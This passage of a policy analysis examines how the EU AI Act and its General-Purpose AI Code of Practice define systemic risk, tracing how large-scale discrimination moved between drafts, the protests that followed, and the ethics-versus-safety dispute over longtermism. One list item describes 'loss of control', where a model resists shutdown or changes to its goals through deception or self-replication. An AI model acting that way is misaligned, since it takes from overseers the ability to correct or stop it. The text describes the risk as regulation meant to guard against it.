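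There are few past cases on which to base that estimate. Carey argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and contrasts this with finance, where crises such as the one in 2008 are well documented. Product-safety methods therefore fit both fundamental rights and systemic risk badly, and the AI safety community's part of the law also deals with risks that are hard to measure.

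### Three readings of "specific"

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read this phrase. One of their test cases is large-scale discrimination, in which AI systematically treats many people worse because of a characteristic such as ethnicity or sex.

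| What has to be specific to advanced models | Large-scale discrimination | Help with making weapons | Weakness of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The category of harm | Excluded, because older models discriminate too | Excluded if older models can give any help | Hardly any risk would be systemic |
| The level of risk | Included if advanced models make it significantly worse | Included if advanced models help attackers significantly more | A grave risk is excluded if older models pose it equally |
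| The capability, which other models may share | Included | Included | Hard to square with Article 51 and the Commission's guidelines |

Legislators can hardly have intended to require a new category of harm. That reading would let the model company in the hospital example leave bias out of its assessment, but it would also exclude cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, which older models can support too. The extra duties in Article 55 would then apply to almost nothing.

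A reading based on the level of risk has better support. It fits the Act's definition of risk, which combines probability and severity. It also fits Recital 110, according to which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Weapons risks can qualify as systemic on this reading even though older models already give attackers some help, provided the newest models give significantly more.

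For discrimination, the answer depends on whether more advanced models are more biased, and the studies that Hacker and colleagues review have mixed results. Training with feedback from people or other AI can reduce some explicit biases in larger models. Implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than its open statements, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. One large study found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that larger models were not reliably fairer.

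Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, partly because more people use advanced models and trust them. To test this argument, suppose that an older model and an advanced one each wrongly reject 2% of qualified minority applicants. If employers use the older model on 10,000 such applicants and the advanced one on a million, wrongful rejections rise from 200 to 20,000. The advanced model does a hundred times more harm because employers use it on more applicants, not because it is more biased.

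Article 3(65) mentions reach separately, as one way a risk can affect the market, so a provider could object that wide use does not make a risk specific to a model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues could reply that people use these models widely because the models are so capable. That is often true, but a cheap, mediocre model can also spread widely. Their conclusion is defensible, but a company with good lawyers would have a fair chance of resisting it.

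The third reading would help rights advocates most. It requires only that a risk come from a capability the most advanced models have, even one that weaker models share, such as producing text. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this broad but concede that it probably is not. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to computation and benchmark performance, which makes little sense if ordinary text generation is enough. In its guidelines, the AI Office also assumes that these capabilities go beyond what generative models can generally do.

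The reading based on the level of risk favours AI safety concerns because it selects harms that grow with capability. False statements, or "hallucinations", fit badly because they tend to become less frequent as models improve. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow way to include them, which is that an advanced model may word its errors more convincingly, with sources that look correct, and more people may act on them. Environmental damage fits more easily, since larger models generally use more energy and water. The reading therefore does not neatly separate the two communities' concerns, and it is not evidence of what either community wanted.

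Hacker and colleagues want the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the decision about which companies must address it, which the Act now combines. Legislators could keep a computation threshold to spare small firms and focus the authorities' work, without implying that smaller models cannot cause systemic harm. The provider of a very large model would then have to assess discrimination even if smaller models were just as biased. This would give rights advocates most of what they want from the definition without removing any safety duty, although the AI Office would have more to check.

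### The Union market, banks and online platforms

A systemic risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". Even if this refers only to commerce, discrimination can qualify. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring prevents employers from finding the best workers, and biased credit scoring restricts some groups' access to capital. But this approach leaves out the insult to the person because it counts only economic loss.

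These scholars prefer to interpret the EU market more broadly, as a legal order that includes fundamental rights. A serious violation of rights would then count as part of the impact on the market. The wording gives this reading some support, because the impact can be "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights. They admit that a provider can still insist on proof of a separate market impact. They would like guidelines or a new recital to clarify the market-impact condition, and they would like legislators to delete it eventually. AI safety advocates also have an interest in deleting it, because the worst effect of losing control of a model is unlikely to be its effect on trade.

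The idea of systemic risk comes mainly from finance. EU financial law defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. In a bank run, the failure of one local bank can frighten the customers of other banks until sound banks fail too. The danger comes from the connections between banks, so even an ordinary bank can start a crisis. The AI Act instead bases systemic risk on the capabilities of individual models. Hacker and colleagues think this contradicts decades of research.

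They propose four criteria of their own: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, potentially irreversible harm, and complexity that allows failures to spread. Large-scale discrimination fits these criteria well. If hundreds of products depend on one biased model, the same error can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation, and many companies may reject the same people. Updating the model later does not restore the jobs and loans those people missed.

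Carey finds the AI Act's concept of systemic risk too open-ended because it also covers the effects of models on society, while in finance systemic risk mainly concerns failures inside the financial system. Hacker and colleagues make the same comparison but find the concept too narrow. Both criticisms can be correct, because the definition restricts the sources of risk but covers a very broad range of possible damage.

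The Digital Services Act contains no definition of systemic risk. Its Article 34 instead lists risks that platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical or mental well-being

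The article clearly covers large-scale discrimination, since it expressly mentions the right to non-discrimination. The law does not require anyone to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced platforms or that it affects the market, although, like the AI Act, the law is based on the treaty's internal market provisions. Hacker and colleagues conclude that this older law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

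Other scholars they cite complain that a list without a definition leaves the meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation by platforms. The Digital Services Act applies to AI only when a very large platform or search engine uses it, so it doesn't cover a recruitment product that a software firm sells to hospitals. When such a platform builds in a model, Recital 118 of the AI Act creates a presumption that the platform's risk assessment also satisfies the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant new systemic risks appear. That presumption makes sense only if someone examines the platform and the model together, because a recommendation algorithm can spread one model's biased output to millions of people.

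Hacker and colleagues cite the spread of nonconsensual sexual images that the chatbot Grok produced on the platform X. They add that image models far from the most advanced have produced similar material, which is a problem for any definition based on the most advanced capabilities. In 2026, legislators added this abuse to the banned uses in Article 5 and left the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

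### Agreement without shared reasons

Most of these critics want clearer concepts, but Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that people with different worries sometimes do better to leave theoretical questions unsettled. Stix was coordinator of the Commission's expert group while writing the paper, a role Smuha had also held. Stix states that the paper contains no confidential information from that work, so it is not evidence of what the group's members argued about.

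Stix and Maas take their proposal from constitutional law. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people accept a practical rule while still disagreeing about why it is right. Stix and Maas recommend this when the disagreement has no solution in sight and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries could accept without sharing a philosophy.

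Two people could support the same law against AI-generated disinformation even if one is thinking about the next election and the other about how well society will cope with far more powerful AI. Stix and Maas also see room for agreement on military AI, research that others might misuse, and opaque systems that steer people's behaviour.

Stix and Maas use history to argue that experts benefit from unity. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnology experts Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced a complicated field to a caricature with two camps. By contrast, experts who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. A few hand-picked cases cannot establish that unity caused the success, but they do illustrate Stix and Maas's concern that politicians will treat quarrelling researchers as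 rival interest groups.

The 2023 campaign over general-purpose AI was a good example of what they had in mind. The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute stressed different harms, but both wanted developers to bear responsibility and asked legislators to close the same loophole. Similarly, people worried about discrimination and people worried about cyberattacks can both support the Act's duty to report serious incidents without having to persuade each other.

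Such an agreement can break down when a new question comes up, because people who never compared their reasons do not know how far they agree. Both communities could accept Article 3(65), which lists both public security and fundamental rights. But their reasons would matter again if someone had to write a short list of risks that every provider must assess, because a person who fears catastrophe would probably start with weapons and one who fears injustice would probably start with discrimination.

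Stix and Maas call agreement between the two sides a "stopgap" and warn that a quick deal on one policy may end a discussion that would have led both to prefer another. They concede that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the underlying dispute is intractable. They also concede that others may reject both assumptions.

Stix and Maas call it a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" when people agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI. People then stop debating the principle, but practice does not change. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements tied to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. By that standard the 2019 Guidelines were a weak agreement, and Metzinger had some reason to call them "deliberately vague". The AI Act contains far more specific measures, including bans, incident reports and impact assessments.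 Its rules on systemic risk are partly specific, since providers must assess such risks but the Act leaves much of the decision about which risks qualify to others.

Stix and Maas pay less attention to who decides what a vague term means. A provider that is first to interpret "systemic risk", when assessing its own model, has a reason to choose the interpretation that requires the least work. Carey likewise warns that the Act leaves key decisions about systemic risk to private companies. Under the reading based on the level of risk, a company can leave out discrimination more easily than cyberattacks. The two communities could therefore get unequal results from wording both had accepted, even if neither tried to gain at the other's expense. The AI Office can overrule a provider, but its guidelines already point away from the reading that would help rights advocates most.

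## The Code of Practice: what changed between drafts

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions both public security and fundamental rights, but a company cannot test a model against a definition, so the Code of Practice had to turn it into a list of risks. The list has to be fairly short because every signatory must work through it. This makes the Code the closest thing to a test of whether one law can serve both the AI ethics and the AI safety communities.

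The Code of Practice went through three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text was published on 10 July 2025. Large-scale discrimination was on the main list of risks in the first two drafts but not in the third. Under the final text, companies must consider this risk but may decide not to assess it in full.

### Who wrote the Code and what signing it does

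The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office looked for people with expertise, experience and independence, including no financial interests. The chairs led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern all providers of general-purpose models. The other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and how companies should organise this work. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. They could comment on each draft, but the chairs decided what went into the next one.

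Nine of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs led the groups on systemic risk, and several came from the AI safety community. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the 2023 pause letter, chaired the group on technical measures. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had promoted computation thresholds. Two other vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had helped build Britain's AI Safety Institute, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the safety organisation FAR.AI. Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on testing models, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the other two groups. Safety researchers had far more influence over this text than over the 2019 Guidelines, whose expert group included no safety organisation.

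Signing the Code is voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance another way.

Accounts differ on how much protection a signature gives. BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback* says that adherence "can create a presumption of compliance", which would require the authorities to treat a signatory as compliant until they had evidence to the contrary. But under Article 55, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have this effect. Until such a standard exists, a provider may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission (2025) describes the code's role in the same way,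 and Parliament's research service also says that only harmonised standards create the presumption. The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office can still find against a signatory.

### Four versions of the list

The table follows the drafts themselves because later summaries are not always reliable. The main lists of systemic risks included discrimination and mentioned rights in the entry on manipulation, but they never included fundamental rights as a whole. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin nevertheless writes that the early drafts counted infringement of fundamental rights as a systemic risk.

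| Version | Risks on the main list | Large-scale discrimination | Privacy | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six | On the main list | Signatories may consider it | Open question |
| December 2024 | Five | On the main list | Signatories must consider it | Signatories must consider them |
| March 2025 | Four | Example "for potential consideration" | Example "for potential consideration" | Examples "for potential consideration" |
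| July 2025 | Four | Example that signatories must draw on when listing possible risks | Same as discrimination | Same as discrimination |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The chairs gave discrimination a single line. They also asked participants which criteria make a risk systemic, so they had listed the risks before settling on a rule for choosing them.

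Some rights advocates already thought this version favoured safety risks over risks to rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected that the chairs had neglected well-documented risks to rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT 2024). Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, similarly warned in *EU AI Act* (2024) that risks with better evidence might receive too few resources. Its researchers then included Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the pause letter on much the same grounds.

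In December the chairs moved automated AI research, a topic that mainly worried safety researchers, into an entry called "loss of human oversight". It was the first topic to lose its own entry. The chairs described discrimination much more fully and gave two examples of how it could become systemic: many organisations might use models for important automated decisions, or a model might pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. They excluded deliberate misuse and lawful free expression.

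The chairs also explained that they had chosen the five risks by asking whether each was specific to high-impact capabilities, how quickly and widely the harm could spread, and whether it was reversible. They had also considered whether major international reports recognised the risk and whether a model's developer could assess it. So in December they still thought discrimination met these tests well enough to stay on the list.

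The AI Office was less sure that the Code should contain such a list. In a box in the same draft, it pointed out that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. It wrote that some of the list "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines.

In December, the chairs renamed one of their drafting principles to use the EU's preferred phrase. It had been called "Support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem", and the new name referred to an ecosystem for "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI". Most of the paragraph below the heading stayed the same, and companies were still to share safety tools and good practice.

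### The chairs' reasons for the March change

The main list in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had only four entries: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination was now in a second list, "for potential consideration", with privacy, freedom of expression and images of sexual abuse. The second list was not limited to rights, since it also included major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure.

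The chairs also narrowed the entry on manipulation. In the December draft, it covered election interference and damage to public debate. In the March draft, it covered models inducing people to make harmful decisions, and the chairs moved risks to democratic processes to the second list.

In a note below the main list, the chairs wrote that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the removed risks serious, but considered them "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws, including EU rules on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. In an online explainer, they added that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished systems than in models. This explanation comes from *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a protest letter whose signatories summarise and dispute it.

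The argument about finished systems has some merit. In the hospital example, the software firm knows what the recruitment product is for and can test it for bias, while the model company cannot test its model for every possible use. But in December the chairs had treated the spread of discrimination through downstream products as a reason to put discrimination on the list. Cyberattacks also depend on how a model is used later, since someone has to give it a target and the means to reach it.

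The argument about capabilities is stronger because it rests on the wording of Article 3(65). But if a risk can qualify because advanced models make it significantly worse, the argument is still open to dispute. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against it. This finding is a reason to test whether discrimination grows with capability, though it does not establish that all discrimination does.

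CDT also examined the other laws one by one and found gaps in each:

- Most of the AI Act's duties on rights apply only to high-risk systems. A product built on a very capable model may fall outside that category, and its maker may be unable to correct a fault in the model.
- Data protection law covers some models, but authorities decide case by case, and companies choose many of the protective measures themselves.
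- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines.
- The Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest technology companies, contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The draft Code also left a gap, because it would have required model providers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but not to share this information with the software firms that built products with their models. CDT concluded that these firms would have to deal with the risk without the information they needed. This is the best answer to the chairs' argument, because dividing the work between model providers and software firms succeeds only if the software firms know what the providers found.

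### What companies could leave out

The March draft required providers to set "risk tiers" for the four main risks, including a level of risk they considered unacceptable. Tiers were optional for all other risks, as the chairs explained in a passage that Tech Policy Press quotes. CDT compared an unacceptable tier to a red line, because a provider whose safeguards were inadequate might have to withhold its model. Rights advocates had lost their red lines in the expert group in 2018, and the March draft now required providers to set them for weapons and cyberattacks but not for discrimination.

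Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. If a provider decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model, nobody had to check that decision.

Critics often called the assessment of rights risks in this draft "optional" or "voluntary". That fairly describes the result, although CDT noted that providers still had to consider the risks they could reasonably foresee. They could then select a risk for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities, which in CDT's view actively discouraged them from looking further.

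### The protests of March 2025

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, had already wanted the second draft to go further. It asked the chairs to recognise "violations of fundamental rights at scale" as a systemic risk and complained that they had used "are encouraged" 30 times. After the third draft, CAIDP, which belonged to three of the four working groups, warned that the Code was moving away from the spirit of the Act. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, thought the third draft had become weaker on rights, transparency and copyright.

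Several critics then wrote jointly to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. Their letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, asked her to put images of sexual abuse and risks to fundamental rights back among the systemic risks. The critics rejected the chairs' argument that companies could comply more easily if the Code followed their existing safety frameworks. They wrote that only one of the frameworks the chairs had cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias. They also argued that a company's choices in training and adjusting a model affect people's rights before anyone builds a product with it.

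The letter's 16 signatories include seven organisations known mainly for their work on rights, children or technology's effects on society: the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, Avaaz, CDT Europe, Digihumanism and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The European Writers' Council, Zetatech and the Stewardship AI Lab also signed, as did four academics or researchers: Chiara Gallese, Karine Caunes, Marta Bieńkiewicz and David Evan Harris.

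The other two signatories, The Future Society and Pour Demain, are close to the AI safety community, although the letter does not describe them that way. The Future Society warned in 2023 about companies racing to build ever more dangerous models. Pour Demain is a think tank whose work includes the safety of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, the best-known safety organisation in Brussels, did not sign. Its absence is weak evidence of opposition, because it may have had other priorities or never received an invitation.

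The two signatures matter more, because these organisations would hardly have asked for discrimination to return to the list if safety advocates had wanted it off to make room for their own concerns. The signatories also did not ask the chairs to remove weapons or loss of control. They wanted a longer list, so the conflict was much smaller than CDT's 2024 complaint would suggest.

Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act sent Virkkunen a separate letter, published on 25 March and cited in the civil society letter. The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented national governments during the Spanish presidency. The others were current and former members of Parliament, including Axel Voss, who had earlier warned against classifying too much AI as high-risk. Together they came from four political groups, including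 some outside the left.

The negotiators wrote that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary. They thought the chairs had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks providers must assess. They argued that a model's capabilities or reach determine whether the rules cover it, and that the provider of a covered model must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues later proposed a similar separation as an improvement to the law, but the negotiators believed they had already written it into the Act.

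Their letter is good evidence that they had not knowingly traded rights away in 2023, but weaker evidence of what the law means. They had agreed to a definition that requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and those words have little effect if every harm caused by a covered model counts as a systemic risk. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other lead negotiator, did not sign, nor did anyone who had represented France, Germany or Italy in the Council. Those governments may have understood the compromise differently.

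### How the final Code works

In July the chairs replaced the main list and the optional list with a new structure. It starts in Appendix 1.1 with five types of risk, all taken from the Act. They cover harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society in general. In a literal sense, the protesters got what they had asked for, because risks to fundamental rights were now among the types of systemic risk. But only the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4 go through a full assessment in every case:

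- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise if a model helps people cause attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to build.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It may result from deception, self-replication or resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated cyberattacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, including cases where a model finds security flaws or writes the programs that exploit them.
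- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

The entry on manipulation best fits both communities' concerns. The chairs restored its reference to democratic processes, which they had removed in March, and kept its reference to exploiting people because of characteristics such as ethnicity or sex. This specified risk could therefore cover a model that targeted an ethnic minority with false voting information, but not one that ranked the same minority's job applications unfairly, because ranking applications is not an attempt to change anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

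Discrimination in hiring has to enter through Measure 2.1, which contains the procedure for finding other systemic risks. The model company in the hospital example would follow these steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It has to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. It must also take into account research, incidents with similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's Scientific Panel.
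2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. Three features from Article 3(65) are essential, starting with the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Six other features count in favour, such as growth with the model's reach, speed and damage that is hard to reverse.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic. If discrimination is not among them, the Code does not require a full assessment of it.
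4. It adds the four specified risks, whatever it concluded in the earlier steps.

All the remaining risks then go through the same assessment. The company works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it and assess it again. Independent outsiders normally test the model too, with exceptions such as a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe.

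Biased ranking would easily pass some of the tests in the second step, but the company could still argue that it lacks the first essential feature because smaller models are just as biased. Bringing rights back in therefore depends on the same dispute over the word "specific" that helped remove discrimination in March.

The July version is still better for rights than the March one. Companies must now look for risks to rights through a required process and report on it to the AI Office, which can question a decision to leave a risk out. The office can also send a company evidence of bias, which the company must consider. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. But rights advocates got less than they had in December, when the chairs had made the decision about discrimination themselves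 and every signatory would have had to assess it.

The nine chairs who wrote the chapter also urged the Commission to interpret the law narrowly. In a statement that accompanies the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they asked it to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were mainly worried about numbers, because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and expected hundreds of models to exceed the computation threshold within a few years. If the AI Office followed this advice, a provider could more easily leave out discrimination, even though the chairs had just included it in the process.

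### Industry access or safety priorities

In an April 2025 investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, blamed the weakening of the Code on industry's access to the drafting. They argued that large technology companies had a structural advantage because model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less direct contact with them.

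The chairs listed the workshops in the second and third drafts, and the speaker in the FAR.AI talk counted more than ten. The speaker mentioned them while praising the expert-led process, arguing that few people know about the most advanced AI and even fewer know how to manage its risks. After the third draft, the European Commission planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, but the chairs had already removed discrimination from the main list of risks by then.

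Much of the third draft fits this explanation. The chairs dropped the performance indicators that would have measured whether companies kept their promises. Providers now had to publish their safety frameworks and reports only where this was necessary to assess or reduce a risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought whistleblower protection had weakened too. None of these changes benefited people worried about catastrophe. Tech Policy Press reports that one participant in a discussion of the draft spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The civil society letter also expressed fear that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to write something that as many companies as possible would sign.

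Other changes fit that explanation less well. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that companies had opposed compulsory outside assessment before release. "Long-termist" organisations, mostly on the safety side, wanted it. The chairs largely sided with the companies in December but made the rule stricter in March, according to CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Not all companies liked the list of four remaining risks, either. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft, criticises the list as a fundamental problem that would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

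The chairs' priorities may also explain why discrimination was taken off the list. The three entries on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control match the main concerns of the AI safety community, to which several chairs belonged, and they may have found it easier to see discrimination as someone else's responsibility. But the same chairs had listed discrimination twice, and their backgrounds did not change between December and March. No safety organisation asked for its removal in the published letters or the comments on the drafts. CSIS's account suggests that these organisations focused on outside assessment instead.

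The two explanations are hard to separate because both would lead to almost the same list of risks. The largest companies had already written voluntary frameworks for dangerous capabilities, in part because safety researchers and governments had urged them to. The chairs would keep weapons and cyberattacks and drop discrimination whether they wanted to make signing easy for those companies or ranked risks as many safety researchers do. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the Code drew largely on what companies were already doing, which is consistent with both explanations.

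Other things also changed that winter. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January, and in February Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. The AI Office had raised doubts about defining systemic risk in a voluntary code, and in July the chairs wrote of "challenging legal constraints". The chairs had also received 336 responses to the second draft. In their notes on the new list, they credited participants with bringing back the name "loss of control" but did not say who, if anyone, had asked them to remove discrimination. Comparing the drafts cannot show how much any one of these causes mattered.

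The partial return of rights in July is easier to explain. The same people were still writing the Code and companies still had access to them, but the March protests had added the main new pressure, including one by legislators who had told Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. The chairs responded by listing fundamental rights as one of five types of systemic risk, but they let each company first decide whether its own model poses such a risk.

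## Positions of campaign groups, officials and researchers since 2024

In March 2025, two organisations close to the AI safety community joined rights groups in asking for discrimination to be put back on the Code's main list of risks. Two months later, speakers on the panel *Out of Alignment* at CPDP, an annual privacy and data protection conference in Brussels, discussed divisions among supporters of AI regulation. In the programme, the panel's organisers described an "absolute cacophony of perspective and ideologies" among people who want rules for advanced AI but disagree about what to regulate and how.

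One of the panel's topics was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. The four speakers came from a Californian university, Delft University of Technology, the Dutch data protection authority and the UN human rights office, and none represented an AI safety organisation. The moderator, Fanny Hidvegi, had belonged to the 2018 expert group and had led Access Now's work on AI. The programme is therefore better evidence of how rights advocates saw the division than of how safety advocates did.

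### The case against longtermism

Much European criticism of AI safety is about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a main priority of policy today. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) argues that longtermists would rather discuss human extinction than regulate the AI that hospitals, employers and public administrations already use. The think tank published the commentary that January, a month after negotiators agreed on the AI Act. It expresses relief that the Act does not mention extinction, although Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had mentioned the risk in a 2023 speech.

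CEPS mainly objects to how longtermists treat time. Governments that compare a policy's costs and benefits usually discount later ones, partly because money has other uses in the meantime and the benefit may never arrive. At a rate of 3% a year, damage of €1 billion a hundred years from now counts as about €52 million today. CEPS writes that longtermists want a rate of zero, at which the damage counts as the full €1 billion. Since many more people may live in the future than now, preventing the worst case then takes priority over everything else.

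CEPS thinks this makes longtermists overlook other threats to humanity, including climate change, pandemics and conflicts driven by disinformation, some of which AI could help reduce. It also argues that people in the future will need more than survival, including education, work and healthy ecosystems.

The discounting argument works only if the catastrophe is far away. CEPS places it "in the very far future", but people who fear advanced AI often expect the danger much sooner. At the same 3% rate, damage of €1 billion in five years still counts as about €863 million today, so the choice of rate makes little difference. CEPS also went too far in writing that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act", since the Future of Life Institute had asked for stricter duties than legislators adopted.

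AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, set out its position in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The group accepts that future people matter and that long-term risks are serious. It rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, arguing that highly capable models already need urgent regulation.

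Loi and colleagues think many people in the debate treat AGI as certain to arrive, so the public discusses how to align it with human values and no longer asks whether companies should build it or within what limits. This criticism fits one of their examples, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. It fits the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky much less well. In an article they cite, he demands that governments "Shut it All Down", so he evidently thinks a halt is possible.

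Loi and colleagues also object to multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of future lives lost, because they think the result hides how little anyone knows about the risk. If there is a 1% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and so prevent a trillion future lives, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this measure, the risk of extinction outweighs any present injustice, however severe. But the 1% comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, whereas an insurer would estimate a probability by counting past cases.

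Their deeper objection is that such calculations are not neutral, even if they seem so because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. A sum of expected lives has no place for a right that nobody may trade away, such as human dignity, so anyone who accepts the sum has already chosen a moral theory in which large benefits can outweigh rights. The 2019 expert group had ruled out trading away dignity in this way, so this objection has a firmer basis in EU policy than the complaint about discounting.

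Loi and colleagues conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate. They argue that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

They argue that human rights violations can weaken democracy, and that weakened democracies may fail to cooperate against threats to humanity's survival. They consider this path to catastrophe about as plausible as AI that pursues the wrong goals, though they admit that it needs empirical research. A longtermist could accept this argument without changing any assumptions, and would then have a reason to defend rights. That reason would not satisfy AlgorithmWatch, since it protects rights only as a means to survival, but it could be enough for the two sides to agree on a particular law.

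The paper's argument also does not apply to everyone in AI safety. People can worry that a model will help criminals attack a hospital next year without holding a theory about trillions of future people. All four risks that signatories of the Code's safety chapter must assess could harm people alive now.

### Money and influence

Loi and colleagues also complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". They report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Rights groups in Europe work with much less. *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a donor briefing from the European AI & Society Fund, reports that the fund has granted €13.6 million to public interest groups in 27 countries since 2020. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is for research and the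 other mostly for campaigning and similar work, but they help explain why rights groups feel outspent by their supposed allies.

The AlgorithmWatch paper relies mostly on American evidence for political influence. Its main example is a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that such funding can put people close to legislators, but not that the same happened in Brussels or that the adviser changed any policy.

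Loi and colleagues also argue that fears about superintelligence suit technology companies because these fears do not threaten near-term profits. That claim is hard to reconcile with the record of the Code, since companies opposed the outside assessments that "long-termist" organisations wanted.

A writer in the safety community made almost the reverse accusation in 2024. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an article mainly about Washington, quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted less attention to "speculative future risks" and more to current problems. The writer suspects that Meta cared less about current problems than about keeping the supporters of regulation divided. Both accusations may be right, because a company can talk about the distant future to avoid a rule on present harms and do the reverse to avoid a rule on dangerous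 capabilities.

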